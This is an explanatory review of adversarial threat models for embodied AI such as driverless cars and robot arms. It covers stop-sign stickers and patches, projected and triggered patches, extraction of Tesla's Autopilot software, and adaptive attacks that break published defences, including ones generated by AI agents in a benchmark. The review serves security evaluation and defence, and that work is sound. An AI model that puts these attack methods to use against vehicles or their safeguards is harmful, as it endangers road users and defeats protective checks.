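# Which adversarial threat models are realistic for embodied AI systems

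## Embodied AI systems and what a threat model specifies

An embodied AI system is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses learned models to decide what to do, and acts physically. Driverless cars, delivery drones and robot arms are examples. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), stresses the loop between acting and sensing, in which the machine's actions change its surroundings and therefore what its sensors pick up next.

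Because embodied AI systems move among people, security researchers have spent years trying to deceive them by putting stickers on traffic signs, laying printed patterns on roads, aiming lasers at sensors and leaving written text in view of robots' cameras. Many of these attacks work well in computer tests. Whether a manufacturer should worry about them depends on who might carry them out, with what knowledge and equipment, and against which machine. A threat model specifies these assumptions, and people who disagree about whether an attack is "realistic" are often assuming different threat models.

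### From camera image to brakes

When a driverless car approaches a stop sign, a camera captures a frame and a detector, usually a neural network, returns labelled boxes around objects such as cars, pedestrians and the sign. One frame is weak evidence, so a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into objects with a position and a speed, and keeps an object for a short while if the detector misses it. A prediction module estimates where the other road users will be in the next few seconds. The planner combines all this with the car's own position and chooses a trajectory, here one that ends at the stop line. A controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The car slows, the sign grows larger in the image, and the process repeats.

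The car's position comes from a separate localisation module, which typically compares satellite positioning or camera images with a detailed map. Many cars also carry radar or LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) and combine the readings so that one sensor can correct another. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review common in computer security), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 121 papers on sensor attacks and found much the same layout in cars, ground robots and drones. The emphasis differs between them. A drone, for example, has to stabilise itself constantly, and its lowest-level controller may run 400 times a second.

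Engineers can inspect what passes between the modules in this design and write safety rules at each point. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier review with the same short title, gave this as the reason industry preferred modular designs. It described the alternative, a single "end-to-end" model that maps images to driving actions, as fit only for demonstrations. By 2025, however, *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reported an industry trend towards end-to-end designs, and used Tesla's camera-only system as its main example of the turn to vision. The counterpart in robotics is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

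An attacker's task depends on whether the system is modular or end-to-end. In a modular car, a wrong label has to get past the tracker, the other sensors and the planner before it affects the car's driving. An end-to-end model may produce no separate label to check. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model may not expose its estimate of the scene or its plan either. Zhang and colleagues left end-to-end driving out of their review, so their findings on how errors disappear in later stages may not apply to it.

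Many real designs fall between the two. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) catalogues nine open-source driving programs from a public competition held in CARLA, a driving simulator. Most use a neural network to predict a short path and a conventional controller to work out the steering. Two also have a fallback rule that steers towards the next GPS target if the predicted path points too far away from it.

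### Adversarial examples

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as an input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The definition does not restrict how the input looks or how far it departs from an ordinary one.

Much of the research has used a narrower notion, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines formally. A changed version x′ of a natural input x is an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between the two inputs and ε is a small budget. Under one common choice of D, no pixel may change by more than ε. The budget lets researchers at least define robustness exactly, as the worst error that any permitted change can cause. Carlini and colleagues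 admit that the definition matches real threats poorly, but they think a model that fails even this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones.

An attacker at a junction can change a road sign but can't set the pixel values in a passing car's camera, which views the sign from a changing distance and angle and in varying light. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks that are feasible under such conditions "physically realizable", and its examples include black and white stickers on road signs. A patch is a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err when it appears in view. It can be large and conspicuous, so a threat model that allows only tiny pixel changes describes it poorly. Physical attacks are also hard to sustain over time because, as *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes, a pattern that works in one frame can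 fail in the next, and the car can correct itself.

### The parts of a threat model

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For machines in public places, it helps to split capabilities into access (what the attacker can touch or alter) and resources (time, skill, money and equipment). A full threat model also names the system under attack and its defences. Without one, a claim of robustness is hard to test fairly, because either no experiment could contradict it or an attack the designers never considered would contradict it immediately.

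A stop sign with a few stickers on it shows how much depends on each part.

The attacker's goal may be to make the car miss a sign, read it as a different one, or react to a counterfeit sign where no real sign stands. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that production cars commonly keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. A hiding attack, which makes the car miss a real sign, therefore has to succeed at every moment when the camera could register the sign, while an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a counterfeit one, has to succeed only once. If the camera gets ten independent looks, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time on each look succeeds overall in about 35% of approaches (0.9 to the tenth power), and an appearing attack that works only 10% of the time on each look succeeds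 in about 65%. The gap is narrower in practice because neighbouring frames are similar, but the appearing attack is still more likely to succeed overall, despite its lower success rate per look.

*Knowledge.* If the attacker designs the stickers with full knowledge of the car's detector (a white-box attack), the test checks whether any stickers of that size can defeat this detector. If the attacker designs them on a public model and hopes they also work on an unknown one (a black-box attack by transfer), the test checks whether the two detectors share a weakness. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as a model's architecture but not its parameters. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that research often treats knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent, which leaves grey-box attacks little studied.

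The attacker's access determines what an attack tests. An attacker who can walk up to the sign once tests the car's perception, while one who can reach the car's software or its detector's training data tests the security of a workshop or supply chain. The car may miss the sign in both cases, but different people would have to fix the problem.

A threat model also specifies the attacker's resources, which limit what the attacker can learn. A team with a copy of the car's software and several weeks can find out how effective a sticker can be at best, while a passer-by with a roll of tape and five minutes can find out only whether crude damage is enough.

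*Defences.* The stickers may be used against a detector alone, or against a car that also has a tracker, a second kind of sensor and an attentive driver. It also matters whether the attacker knows about these safeguards and has designed the stickers to get round them.

Wong and colleagues give an unusually complete threat model. Their attacker wants a self-driving car to stop or leave its lane. The attacker knows the parameters of the network that processes camera images, but has no access to the rest of the driving program and cannot alter the GPS or LiDAR readings. The attacker places one patch on a road, sign or building in a public place and cannot adjust it afterwards. The patch need not be discreet, because no human is driving.

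Under these terms, an attack's success depended heavily on its goal. Attacks meant to stop the car often worked across the three driving programs tested. Attacks meant to steer it off course had to mislead the network and then get past the controller and any GPS rule, which sometimes overruled the network's bad prediction. An attacker who knew those rules in advance might have done better, but that would have been a different threat model.

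### The ladder of tests

Researchers can try the same stickers in settings that come closer and closer to a car driving itself.

| Test | What happens to the stop sign | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Digital attack | Researchers edit a stored image of the sign | The detector misses the sign in the edited image |
| Physical component test | They print the stickers, film the sign and run the footage through the detector | The detector misses the sign in a frame |
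| System-level test | They take a complete product, such as a production car, past the sign | The product gives a wrong output or action, for instance no stop sign on the dashboard |
| Closed-loop test | A real or simulated car drives itself towards the sign, and each action changes the next image | The car crosses the stop line |

Researchers use "system-level" in slightly different ways. Shen and colleagues reserve it for closed-loop tests, in which the system's perception affects how the vehicle drives. This excludes tests in which a person drives a production car and watches its display to see how it reads a sign, even though those tests use the whole product. Only about a quarter of the works they surveyed included a system-level evaluation in this stricter sense.

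An attack's success rate against a detector is a poor guide to its effect on the whole vehicle. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured how often several detectors missed printed stop signs altered by published attacks, filmed from 45 metres down to 4. The highest score was 71.2%, against YOLO v2. The study then built the measured miss rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The car never ran the stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The attacks were weak at close range, and the tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

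The 71.2% figure overstates the effect of the stickers. It is a simple average over nine distance bands, and beyond 20 metres YOLO v2 also missed the untouched sign. The same average for the untouched sign is about 66%, so the stickers added roughly five percentage points. The zero did not last either, because the researchers later redesigned the attack around the car's braking behaviour and raised the rate of violations by around 70%.

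Robot arms show a similar gap even with no attacker present. Gao and colleagues describe a comparison of six versions of a robot's control model. Success on the real robot correlated only weakly with how closely each version reproduced recorded actions (r = 0.308), but strongly with success in a carefully matched simulator (r = 0.924). They caution that this agreement between simulator and robot holds only for the models and tasks compared, and that simulators rely on assumptions about perception and contact that can fail. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) goes further and recommends closed-loop tests on physical hardware.

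Even within a single rung, differences in goal and scoring make results hard to compare. A 90% rate of hiding a sign in individual frames is not equivalent to a 90% rate of making a false sign register at least once. Gao and colleagues also point out that 90% success with retries is not the same as 90% at the first attempt. For robots that plan in words, Liu and colleagues recommend separately reporting the share of trials in which the plan meets the attacker's goal and the share in which the final physical state does. The difference shows how much of the attack's success was lost between planning and physical action.

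### Three meanings of "realistic"

People who call an attack realistic may mean that it is *feasible*, *consequential* or *likely*. An attack is feasible if someone with the stated knowledge, access and resources can carry it out in the physical world. It is consequential if it makes the machine do something harmful, and likely if someone with a reason to interfere would choose it over the alternatives. Printed patches and road trials provide evidence about feasibility, and closed-loop tests provide evidence about consequences. Judging likelihood requires evidence about motives and past incidents, which laboratory work cannot supply. Liu and colleagues warn against inferring likelihood from the literature, since the number of papers on an attack measures academic attention rather than how often anyone attempts it.

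The altered stop signs of 2023 satisfy the first claim but not the second. Researchers printed them on ordinary large-format paper, and some detectors missed them, but the simulated car stopped every time. The redesigned version was consequential, at least in simulation, but it is still unclear whether anyone would carry out such an attack. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

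Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and already happens. It is clearly feasible and much more likely than an attack that uses a computed pattern. The harm depends on how the car handles a missing sign, which its designers have to plan for anyway because wind also blows signs down.

Evaluators disagree about which of these claims should shape a test. Some think a machine should face the strongest attacker, who knows its models completely, because a system that withstands this attacker should also withstand weaker ones. Others start from the most likely attacker, who has something to gain and picks the easiest method that works. A third group judges an attack by what the whole machine does, so a detector's error matters only if the car or robot then acts wrongly.

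## The case for testing against the strongest attacker

Supporters of worst-case evaluation, many of whom have spent years breaking published defences, want a machine tested against an attacker who knows everything about it, including its defences, and has ample time and computing power. They argue that attackers study a defence and adapt to it, that manufacturers' secrets tend to become known, and that attacks improve during the years a vehicle stays on the road. They add that a system that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one with the same means of attack.

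Testing against the strongest attacker also makes sense when nobody intends harm. Carlini and colleagues point out that random testing rarely exposes rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. Someone who searches for it deliberately may be much more likely to find it, and if a capable searcher finds nothing, the failure is unlikely to happen by chance either.

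### Defences that passed weak tests

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works and limited only by the threat model. Published defences have a poor record against such attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples. It also describes a study of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, in which researchers found that seven relied on the same flaw and circumvented all seven at least partly.

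Most attack programs follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's error. Some defences make the gradient uninformative, so these programs stop finding adversarial examples even though the examples still exist. An attacker who realises this can search for them in another way.

By 2020 many researchers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried this. The designers had often stopped too early or used an attack that didn't suit the defence.

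Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), writing about language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, one who adapts to its design and has no artificial limit on computing power. They tested twelve recent defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against two of them, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assessed only whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break, and they consider a defence insecure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day.

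Image defences still show the same pattern. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple ways of cleaning up the images that AI agents see when they browse web shops. Compressing the images kept accuracy at 40% against an attacker unaware of the defence, but accuracy fell to about 8% against one who knew about it. When random noise was added instead, accuracy fell from about 40% to 12%. The samples were small, but the drops are well outside the margins of error.

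None of these tests involved a machine that moves. Patches that hide pedestrians from an object detector are a closer case. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences against them. Attackers who knew the defence could bypass several, including SAC, which is meant to locate the patch and remove it from the image. Zmask and Jedi held up better because they detect properties that a patch needs to work, and a patch that suppresses those properties loses much of its effect. PAD also held up, but Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a complex model that is hard to optimise against. That is weaker evidence of security, because attackers have often defeated such defences with better optimisation methods. PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image and tended to mistake people for patches in physical trials, so a car couldn't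 use it in its present form.

### Leaked secrets

Supporters of worst-case evaluation cite Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They apply it even though manufacturers don't publish the models in their cars, which makes an attacker's job harder. Carlini and colleagues allow some secrets, provided that the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a car's neural network is hard to replace because the manufacturer must retrain it and update every vehicle. The new network may also share the old one's weaknesses, since adversarial examples often transfer between models with different designs and training data.

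Several teams have shown that protected models and software can be extracted. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered a neural network's parameters from a commercial processor board made for small devices. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attacker needed physical access to the board, knowledge of the network's architecture, the ability to choose its inputs and about ten days of measurements. *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), a talk at the CCC's hacker congress in Germany, described how researchers had extracted code and user data from the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driving assistant. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues extended this work to the computer's 2023 generation. They concluded that the model's parameters were also at risk, and that this kind of access would let outsiders study adversarial attacks on the system.

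This is good evidence that a skilled team with one car on a bench can learn what the manufacturer meant to hide. Cars that run the same model share its weaknesses, so studying one car may be enough to find weaknesses in the others. However, none of these projects used what it extracted to build a physical attack, and Kühnapfel and colleagues think outsiders are losing the opportunity to analyze these systems.

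Attackers sometimes don't need to extract a model because it is already public. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that Gmail's malware filter relied on a file-sorting model that Google had published, with exactly the same parameters. An attacker could gain full knowledge of that model by downloading it. By changing a handful of bytes in each malicious file, the researchers fooled the model in 90% of cases. Some robot-control models are also public.

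### Long service lives

A car may stay on the road long after its designers last tested it. Tesla introduced its Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers in 2016 and 2017. In December 2025, Katze's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* described a flaw in the computers' chip that no software update can repair. The manufacturer can replace the detector with a software update, but it can't cheaply replace the chip or the cameras. Attacks on other sensors have also improved, notably those that aim lasers at LiDAR.

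Adapting an attack also takes less human labour than it used to. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own careful treatment. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for published defences and asked them to produce working attacks. The best agent succeeded against 21% of the defences implemented in real research code. The agents used models from early 2025, and much stronger ones are now available.

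A test cannot include attacks that have not been invented yet. Testing against an attacker with full knowledge and a generous budget leaves some margin for future attacks, though nobody can say how many years of progress that margin covers.

### Why full knowledge covers partial knowledge

The fourth premise has a short proof. Let S be the set of alterations an attacker can make, and let L(x′) be the harm that results when the machine receives the altered input x′. An attacker with little knowledge may pick a poor x′ from S. A perfectly informed attacker picks the x′ in S that maximizes L, so no other attacker limited to S can cause more harm. If the machine tolerates that maximum harm, it tolerates every attacker limited to S. But a machine that withstands an uninformed attacker may still fail against an informed one, because the uninformed attacker may have chosen poorly.

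Everything depends on both attackers having the same S. A car that withstands every possible sticker may still be vulnerable to a laser.

Real tests also fall short of the perfectly informed attacker, because researchers have to search for the worst alteration and can miss it. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing white-box attacks with ones that don't use the model's gradients. If the gradient-free attack does better, the white-box attack has probably gone wrong, and its failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

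### What a white-box result shows

A successful white-box attack proves that the tested model has a weakness within the stated set of alterations. It does not show whether a real attacker could find that weakness, or whether the vehicle would then drive dangerously. Other attacks may still succeed where one white-box attack has failed, so a failed attack does not prove that the model has no weakness.

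An attack gives an upper bound on robustness. Suppose a detector finds every sign in a test set, but the best attack so far makes it miss 60% of them. Its worst-case detection rate is then at most 40%, and a better attack could lower that figure. A lower bound requires a proof that no permitted alteration can succeed on particular images. If the proof covers 10% of the signs, the worst-case detection rate is between 10% and 40%.

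A defense may pass an evaluation and still fail against an attack that the evaluation left out. Zheng and colleagues tested SAC on a type of patch that was not in its training data, and the detector's average precision, a score out of 100 for how accurately it finds people, was only about 4. After they retrained SAC on a more varied set of patches that still left out that type, the score rose to 71.

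Proofs remove the dependence on which attacks the evaluator thought of, but they apply only to a defined set. Randomised smoothing, one of the main methods, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the model's answers. If the leading label wins a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up p₂, no change smaller than r can alter the result, where

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

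Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, the method uses cautious estimates of both shares, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of about 1.7, so the guarantee, though valid within r, does not cover even a very small sticker.

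Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that such a guarantee covers only whether the model's answer will stay the same, not whether it is correct. An image that someone has already altered can therefore receive a certificate for its wrong label. Carlini and colleagues also note that the proofs apply to specific images, whereas a car constantly encounters new ones.

### The wrong set of actions

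A test that allows only tiny pixel changes can give the attacker complete knowledge of the system but the wrong abilities. The attacker can't use a large sticker but can adjust every pixel in the camera's image.

The strongest objection to this approach, as researchers have usually practised it, is that a result against one kind of attack may not hold for others. This applies to both passes and failures. A model that passes may be defenceless against a patch, a rotation or a shift in position. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Worst-case robustness across the attacks fell below random guessing. Training a model on adversarial examples gives lasting protection against the kind used, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that this protection doesn't extend to other threat models.

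Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and say that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. "Necessary" is too strong for a machine that an attacker can reach only through its surroundings, because a camera model could fail only on pixel changes that nobody can produce in the street. Carlini and colleagues make the more cautious claim that a model that fails on small pixel changes will almost certainly fail realistic tests too. That is a reasonable expectation about fragile models, but it doesn't follow from the definitions.

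Supporters can reply that full knowledge and small changes are separate assumptions. An evaluator can drop the limit on pixel changes, define S as the patches an attacker could actually place, and still assume that the attacker knows the whole system. Zheng and colleagues take this approach when they generate patches with full knowledge of each detector. Proofs can also cover such patches. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, whose designers proved that no patch within their threat model can hide certain objects from the detector. DetectorGuard lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 1% in tests that included driving images.

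The reply answers the objection, but proofs of this kind require limits on the number and size of the patches. For ObjectSeeker, another such method, the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison with a single patch, the two certified defences raised one detector's average precision from 32 to about 69, while the best uncertified one raised it to 87. That comparison used an existing attack, which favours defences without a proof. A more fundamental problem is that knowledge of machine learning can't settle how large a patch to allow, how many, or where. Supporters of worst-case testing therefore need some of the evidence about real attackers that their critics start from.

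### What would change their minds

Carlini and colleagues accept that the design of a test should depend on its purpose. They contrast a spam filter whose attackers can't access the model with a study of the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision. They also accept that a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy may not be worth using when attacks are very unlikely and errors do little harm. The lack of recorded attacks on self-driving cars would probably not be enough to persuade them to drop worst-case testing, because motives can change and researchers can look for rare failures whether or not a real attacker exists. Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they are studying real-world security or advancing scientific understanding, and the lack of a real attacker is an objection only to the first.

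A defence that relies on a secret would be more persuasive if the secret could be kept. After breaking Gmail's file-sorting model, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues helped build a version that keeps a small amount of information from the attacker. A well-resourced attacker succeeded only 20% of the time, even when changing roughly four times as many bytes, and Google deployed the defence. The researchers consider it reasonable to aim for a model that is hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest link. Nasr and Carlini also co-wrote the paper that sets no limit on the attacker's budget, so even leading advocates of worst-case testing apply a more modest standard to a product in use.

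The most convincing evidence that a car or robot can withstand physical attacks would be that several independent teams, each with full access to the machine and months to work, had failed to find any physical alteration that defeats it. A proof would also be convincing if it covered patches of realistic size and number and could be computed fast enough for driving. If fully informed attackers did no better with printed patches than uninformed ones, there would be much less reason to run white-box tests.

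## The case for testing against the likeliest attacker

Critics of worst-case testing ask how an attacker could most easily reach their goal. Gilmer and colleagues made this argument after surveying well over fifty papers on defending models against small image changes. They asked whether an attacker in the scenarios that such papers used as motivation would choose this kind of attack over one that involves no machine learning.

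An attack on a stop sign was perhaps the most common scenario. Stickers that mislead a detector take effort and expertise to design, and they may not work on the model in a particular car. An attacker can avoid both problems by knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it, which prevents any model from detecting it in any light or from any angle.

Ivan Evtimov, who had helped design the best-known stickers, later reached a similar conclusion from inside industry. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. They found that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. They recommend that a threat model weigh what attackers stand to gain against the resources they need.

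### What a computed attack adds

This argument suggests testing any proposed attack by asking what it would give the attacker that a cruder method would not. Suppose a method has probability P of success, G is the attacker's gain if it succeeds, and C is what it requires of the attacker, including time, money and the risk of arrest. A rational attacker picks the method with the largest P × G − C. If two methods serve the same goal, G is the same for both, so a computed pattern with a higher C and a lower P than the crude method is always the worse choice. To be worth choosing, the pattern has to achieve something the crude method can't, or be safer for the attacker.

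An attacker who wants cars to drive through a junction without stopping, and doesn't care which cars or whether anyone notices, can knock down the stop sign. Stickers computed to hide the sign from a car's vision system would achieve nothing more for this attacker. A car that handles missing signs by checking a map can handle a hidden sign the same way, so a separate test with computed stickers adds little.

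That conclusion applies only to goals an attacker can achieve by removing a sign. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers programmed a test vehicle to drive straight ahead and showed it a series of patches on a phone screen. Its steering followed whichever patch was displayed, and it completed the full sequence of manoeuvres in both test environments. Removing a sign can't steer a car, so this attack should be compared with other ways of misdirecting one. Evtimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which ordinary projected images, such as false lane markings, were enough to make a vehicle stop or leave its lane.

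A sign that still looks normal to people is a harder case. A fallen sign affects human drivers too, and one of them may report it, whereas stickers can leave a sign readable to people while machines miss it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety may help an attacker deny intent or keep the attack going for longer. But they could not find a real product whose attackers needed a change that nobody could see.

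An attack can often succeed even when people see the change, as long as they do nothing about it. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) points out that stickers on road signs are not unusual and don't prompt anyone to remove them immediately. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), however, notes that the most effective patches often cover the main content of the sign, and that keeping one in place for long without detection remains difficult. How much the attacker gains from a readable sign therefore depends partly on how quickly the local authority cleans its signs.

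The advantage largely disappears when a person checks the machine's work. Gilmer and colleagues describe a driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but this achieves little if a human reviews the photograph. At a guarded checkpoint, a good prosthetic disguise fools both the guard and the camera, while specially printed glasses fool only the camera. A driverless car may have nobody on board to check, so a readable but altered sign keeps more of its advantage.

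Computed attacks are most useful to an attacker who wants to affect one particular vehicle. A fallen sign or an ordinary sticker affects every car that passes. *SLAP* (2020) rejects stickers for this reason, and because passengers would become suspicious when car after car failed to stop. Its attacker instead projects a pattern onto the sign from a distance. *TPatch* (2024) proposes a patch that needs a trigger to take effect, partly so that a pilot car sent ahead won't discover it. The patch in *SwitchPatch* (2025) is harmless until the lighting or a nearby object changes.

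These designs pass the test because a fallen sign can't be aimed at one target. To target one vehicle, the attacker has to know where it will be and act at the right moment. Someone who knows that much could also interfere with the vehicle in ordinary ways, so the threat model has to include a reason the attacker would want the machine's own error to cause the harm.

### Evidence from other fields

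Most of the evidence about how attackers choose their methods comes from spam, phishing and fraud, where attacks are routine. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades, and no evidence that anyone had computed gradients.

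Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so query counts alone would not have shown the time spent. Research papers rarely account for the resources an attack takes. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Three of these gave a cost in money, and none measured the human effort.

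The phishing sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would not include an attack that made the detector confidently accept a page. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove whether they do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) extends their argument to software that monitors networks for intruders. The argument extends less obviously to cars, because a phisher can send thousands of messages and profit from the few that get through, while someone attacking a car gets far fewer attempts.

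Attackers might also find the same weaknesses without gradients. Nasr and colleagues, in their study of Gmail's file-sorting model, consider an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This is practical against software that answers thousands of queries, but with a car, each trial may require another drive past the sign. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew every component of a system seldom succeeded on the first attempt.

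A larger number of attacks carry the label "real-world", and Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined eight of them. Most came from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the rest from prominent papers. Raff and colleagues list six reasons why such a case may carry less risk than it appears to:

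- The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
- The attack would not give a real attacker what they wanted.
- Ordinary security measures would largely have prevented it.
- Researchers tested it only on curated data, without the rest of the system.
- Academics attacked a realistic or working system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to.
- An outsider reported the flaw and the company fixed it, with no confirmed malicious use.

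One of the eight was a patch worn on a hat to defeat face recognition. It met three of these conditions, and any guard would also see from the conspicuous patch that the wearer had something to hide. The clearest crime was a fraud against a Chinese tax office. Thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues think that stronger identity checks, such as registration in person, would have prevented much of it.

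By contrast, Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, counted 89 real-world attack scenarios, drawn from ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and the research literature. The two studies had different purposes, but their results show how much such a count depends on whether it includes demonstrations by researchers. The sixth reason is also weaker than the others, because a reported flaw may be one that a criminal would have used. For example, outsiders reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance and learned how to disguise malicious files. Anyone could obtain the product and study it, just as anyone can buy and study a car, so Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies there.

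For *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI, of whom 201 answered every question. The anonymous survey ran from April to July 2023 and asked what outsiders could see or alter in the respondents' systems. Only 4.1% reported enough outside access for a white-box attack on a finished model, while 34.6% reported enough for a black-box one. Eight of the eleven black-box attack papers used for comparison described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a query limit in that range. More than a third allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit.

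Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, although all six kinds of attack they studied were possible against some respondents' systems. Their figures cover only access channels that the respondents knew about. The researchers who extracted code from Tesla's Autopilot computer did not use such a channel, so 4.1% is not an upper limit on white-box attacks. Only 9.2% of the sample, about 25 people, worked for carmakers or their suppliers.

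### Objections to the comparison

Crude damage is easy to notice, and someone will repair it. A subtle pattern could stay in place for weeks and mislead many more cars, if it works often enough. Suppose a fallen sign affects every car for one day before a crew replaces it. With the same traffic, a pattern that fools one car in twenty must stay up for twenty days to affect as many. The extra time helps an attacker who wants lasting disruption, but not one who wants a single crash.

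Copying is a more serious problem, because copying an attack takes much less expertise than creating one. Gilmer had already co-written *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which notes that people could share a patch online for others to print and use. Ian Goodfellow, another co-author of the 2018 paper, added a related reservation to it that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, as well as on how many there are.

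A copied patch still has to work on a car that its designer may never have examined. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. The manufacturer can also download the patch and train its detector to resist it, but this may take a while. Evtimov and colleagues saw flaws persist for long periods because other software depended on the old model's outputs. A test built around the likeliest attacker should therefore include published patches that anyone can print, though it may leave out attackers who would compute new ones.

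A rare attacker can also do great harm. Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to weigh frequency against harm. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model makes errors on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors are equally harmful and robust training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worth using when z < pA. With A at 95% and p at 1%, that means a loss of less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

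If an error caused by an attacker costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same model gives

z < kpA / (1 − p + kp).

With one attack per million inputs and k = 10,000, the acceptable loss is about 0.94 points, almost the same as before. Severe harm can therefore justify protection against very rare attacks. But k may be close to 1 for a stop sign, because a car that misses the sign by accident can cause the same crash as one misled by stickers. k is larger if the attacker can choose the most dangerous moment or affect many cars at once. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to many customers. A carmaker that runs one model across its whole fleet resembles such a supplier.

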